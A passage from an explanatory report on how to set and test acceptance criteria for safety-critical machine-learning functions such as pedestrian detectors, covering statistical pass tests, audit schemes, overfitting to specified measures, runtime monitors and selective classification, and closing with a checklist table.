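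The test should include more than 2,750 encounters. If B's true miss rate is exactly 2%, it has only about an even chance of passing a test of that size, which requires missing 55 people or fewer. An 80% chance of passing requires about 5,600 encounters.

A regulator could set a weaker criterion and accept any observed rate up to 2.5%, but a version with a true rate of 3% would then pass a test of 1,000 encounters about one time in five. This would leave pedestrians to bear the uncertainty in the test result. Because the function can kill, the developer should bear it instead, by having to prove that the true rate is within the limit.

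### Certification by domain, minimum and random sample

The audit scheme of TÜV Austria, which Schweighofer and colleagues describe, builds on this kind of test. It requires the developer to define the application domain in three parts:

1. How the inputs arise in practice and where people will use the function.
2. Which technical conditions an input has to meet, such as camera settings.
3. How to draw independent samples from the domain, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

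The third part matters because an accuracy figure is ambiguous without it. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a function that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% are red. On a random sample of production, the function can reach 80% accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the sample instead has equal numbers of each colour, the function must classify at least 60% of the red parts correctly to reach 80%.

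If a tenth of the detector's encounters are at night, a random sample must contain 27,500 encounters to include 2,750 at night. Sampling day and night separately requires far fewer encounters.

Next, the developer sets minimum performance requirements based on the function's purpose, the law and an analysis of the possible consequences of its errors. These requirements can include limits on unfairness as well as error. Where accuracy and fairness conflict, the requirements rule out some possible compromises, and the developer may choose any of the rest.

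A statistical test has to show that the function exceeds every minimum. Schweighofer and colleagues calculate that 94 correct answers out of 100 are not enough to show an accuracy above 90%, but 188 out of 200 are.

Repeated testing weakens this guarantee. If a developer submits 20 inadequate versions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. One remedy that Schweighofer and colleagues propose is to test updates in a fixed order, each at the full 5%, and stop as soon as one fails. Another is to divide the 5% among the planned tests in advance. Testing can then continue after a failure, but each test is harder to pass.

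The scheme defines a pass more clearly than most standards do. Its weak point is the written domain definition, which people may interpret differently. Schweighofer and colleagues appeal to how an average informed user would understand it, as courts do in product liability cases, but one such user might include freezing rain in "varying weather" and another might not. Auditors have also found developers who imitated an operating condition with image filters, so neither the training nor the test data included the real condition.

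### When developers optimise the pass mark

Any numerical criterion gives developers a reason to improve the number instead of the quality it stands for. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Luz de Araujo, 2024) defines specification overfitting as improving a specified measure at the expense of the main task or of other requirements. Its survey of 74 influential papers suggests that researchers pay little attention to how such measures should be used. In 62 of the papers, researchers tried to improve an additional measure, such as one for fairness or robustness, but only 48 papers examined the effect on other measures. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use the measure, and only one gave a concrete recommendation.

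According to Luz de Araujo, the EU's AI Act rests on two unstated assumptions: that every requirement has a measure that captures it accurately, and that changing a system to satisfy one measure does not harm its overall performance. The experiments on adversarial training and on equalising error rates contradict the second assumption.

If the test for the 2.5% limit uses dummies on a track, developers can meet it by training on more dummies, which may not improve performance with real pedestrians. They can also remove blurred images from the test, or define "night" to include the bright hour after sunset. Even a team acting in good faith will drift towards such choices if it keeps whichever version gets the best test result.

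A system is less likely to satisfy two measures of the same requirement by accident than one. The developers could report misses on the track and on public roads, and break each down by groups that were not used in training. An independent body should hold the test data, and Schweighofer and colleagues want to prevent even the development team from inspecting them. These precautions make overfitting easier to notice, but developers can also adapt to a second measure after enough attempts.

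### Changing the system around the detector

The developers may not have to choose between versions A and B, because a car can tell day from night and could run A by day and B after dark. With 10% of encounters at night, the pair would miss 65 people in 10,000, fewer than either version alone, and no stratum would be worse off. The developers would have to test the switch between versions at dusk and in tunnels, and the computer would have to store two networks. Under ALARP, they would have trouble arguing that the extra testing and storage are too great a burden.

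They could instead narrow the operating domain and use version A only by day, where it easily meets the limit. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what happens at night. A driverless shuttle can stay in the depot, but if a driver-assistance system switches off its automatic braking at dusk, the people it would have detected lose that protection. A detector that misses 4% of them is better than none, so a strict limit on assistance systems can do harm if the alternative is a driver without help.

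A second sensor could also bring version A within the limit. To reduce the night-time miss rate from 4% to 2.5%, a radar would have to detect at least 37.5% of the pedestrians the camera misses at night. The radar's detection rate for pedestrians in general doesn't show whether it can do this, because people who are hard for the camera to detect may also be hard for the radar to detect. The developers have to test both sensors on the same encounters and count the false alarms the radar adds.

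### What a runtime monitor can detect

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of runtime monitor and built one of each for a function that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An operating-domain monitor checks the conditions against fixed rules. Theirs compares the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach, for example a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles.
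- An unfamiliar-input monitor compares the image with the training data. Theirs measures brightness, colour saturation, visual complexity and the amount of edges, and rejects extreme values.
- A model-error monitor looks for signs that the function itself is going wrong. Theirs compares values inside the network with those that accompanied correct detections in training.

The three monitors cover different failures. To test the second and third, Dario and colleagues added fog, blur, noise and other disturbances to 2,212 test images but left the position data unchanged. The operating-domain monitor could not detect any of these disturbances, even fog, which was outside the domain, because it had no information about the weather. The domain also made training harder, because only 64% of the 12,212 training images met its position limits, even though the dataset was designed for this task.

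Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a weak substitute for detecting errors. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a function can give a correct output for an unfamiliar image and a wrong one for a familiar image. They also note that most methods were made for classifying whole images and very few for finding objects in them. Evidence from roads is no more encouraging, since Tesla estimated that its improved visibility monitor might have affected three of nine crashes. TÜV Austria's scheme asks developers to list unusual situations and test the monitor on samples from each, which is sensible but leaves out any situation the developers did not list.

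*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a good monitor as one that makes the system safer without making it less available. In practice, monitors usually reduce availability, so Dario and colleagues measure the dangerous images that the monitor rejects, the dangerous ones it accepts and the safe ones it rejects. Suppose a monitor rejects 60% of version B's misses and 5% of everything else. In 1,000 night encounters, it would catch 12 of the 20 misses and reject 49 correct detections. That might be acceptable, but the monitor also runs when the road is empty. In a million images with 100 pedestrians, it would reject about 50,000 harmless images.

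Rejecting an image helps only if the system can then do something safe. A pilot can abandon the landing and try again. A car could slow down after a rejection, but not 50,000 times. If the car instead ignores the rejected image, it misses any object that had been correctly detected there. One practitioner whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed reported this problem, saying that passing every detection through a second check lowers the share of real objects detected. Another objected that safety now depends on the monitor, when it should come from the monitor and the learned function together.

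### Who benefits when a function rejects uncertain cases

The simplest monitor rejects cases in which the function has low confidence and passes them to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets, including the photographs of blond celebrities and a set of chest X-rays. As more cases were rejected, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on all five, but accuracy for the worst group in the celebrity photographs fell. In MultiNLI, the set of sentence pairs, rejecting half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

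This happens because functions often make high-confidence errors on the groups for which they perform badly. Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which is the function's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Rejecting uncertain cases removes those with margins near zero. The following calculation uses a rejection threshold of 1 and three invented groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

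| Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy after rejection | Share of cases still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Rejection cuts the first group's error rate by nearly three quarters and the second's by about two fifths. In the third group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if accuracy starts below 50%.

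Shortcuts produce such confident errors. In the X-rays, the task was to find fluid around the lungs, and many patients with this condition had already been treated with a chest tube. A function that relies on the tube can classify untreated patients as healthy with high confidence, even though they most need the diagnosis. Similarly, a detector that detects no trace of a person in dark clothes may report an empty road with high confidence, and a confidence check would not catch the error.

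After Jones and colleagues trained the functions with group DRO to perform similarly across groups, rejecting uncertain cases helped every group, though small gaps remained in two datasets. Developers should therefore reduce the differences between groups before adding a confidence threshold, and report errors and rejections separately for each group.

Human review of rejected cases is impossible when a car has to brake within a second. Human reviewers also make mistakes, as when a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that it could pass a school bus. Hospitals have time for review, but the groups with the most rejections also wait longest. Cresswell reports that people given a set of possible answers decide more accurately when the set is small. Groups for which the function performs worse get larger sets, so they benefit less. Requiring the sets to be equally likely to include the right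 answer for every group makes this worse, because it enlarges those groups' sets further.

### A checklist of acceptance criteria

The checklist synthesises the evidence above. No regulator has published it in this form, and the numerical limits depend on the use.

| Criterion | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer defines the operating domain and how to sample from it | An outsider can draw a comparable sample | People interpret the text differently, and it omits conditions nobody thought of |
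| The miss rate stays below a limit in every stratum | A 95% upper bound from independent encounters | Rare strata need many trials, and averages hide smaller groups |
| The false-alarm rate stays below a limit | Long recordings of ordinary use | A strict limit can push developers to accept more misses |
| No group gets worse results unless another group benefits | Group miss rates, compared with those of the best unconstrained version | Group labels may be missing, and small groups give imprecise rates |
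| Performance holds in new places and seasons | Tests at sites that supplied no training data | The next site may differ in another way |
| The function resists tampering, where tampering is plausible | Attacks by outsiders, and proofs for small networks | A better attack may still succeed |
| The function, other sensors and monitor meet the limits together | Misses and rejections of the complete system in each stratum | Tests include only the unusual inputs that someone imagined |
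| Each requirement has a second measure | Independently held test data and records from use | Developers can adapt to both measures over time |
| Further risk reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth | A list of rejected measures with their costs and benefits | The value of a life and the meaning of "grossly" are judgements |
| Every update meets all the criteria again | Fresh test data and a fixed allowance for lucky passes | Repeated testing is slow and delays useful corrections |
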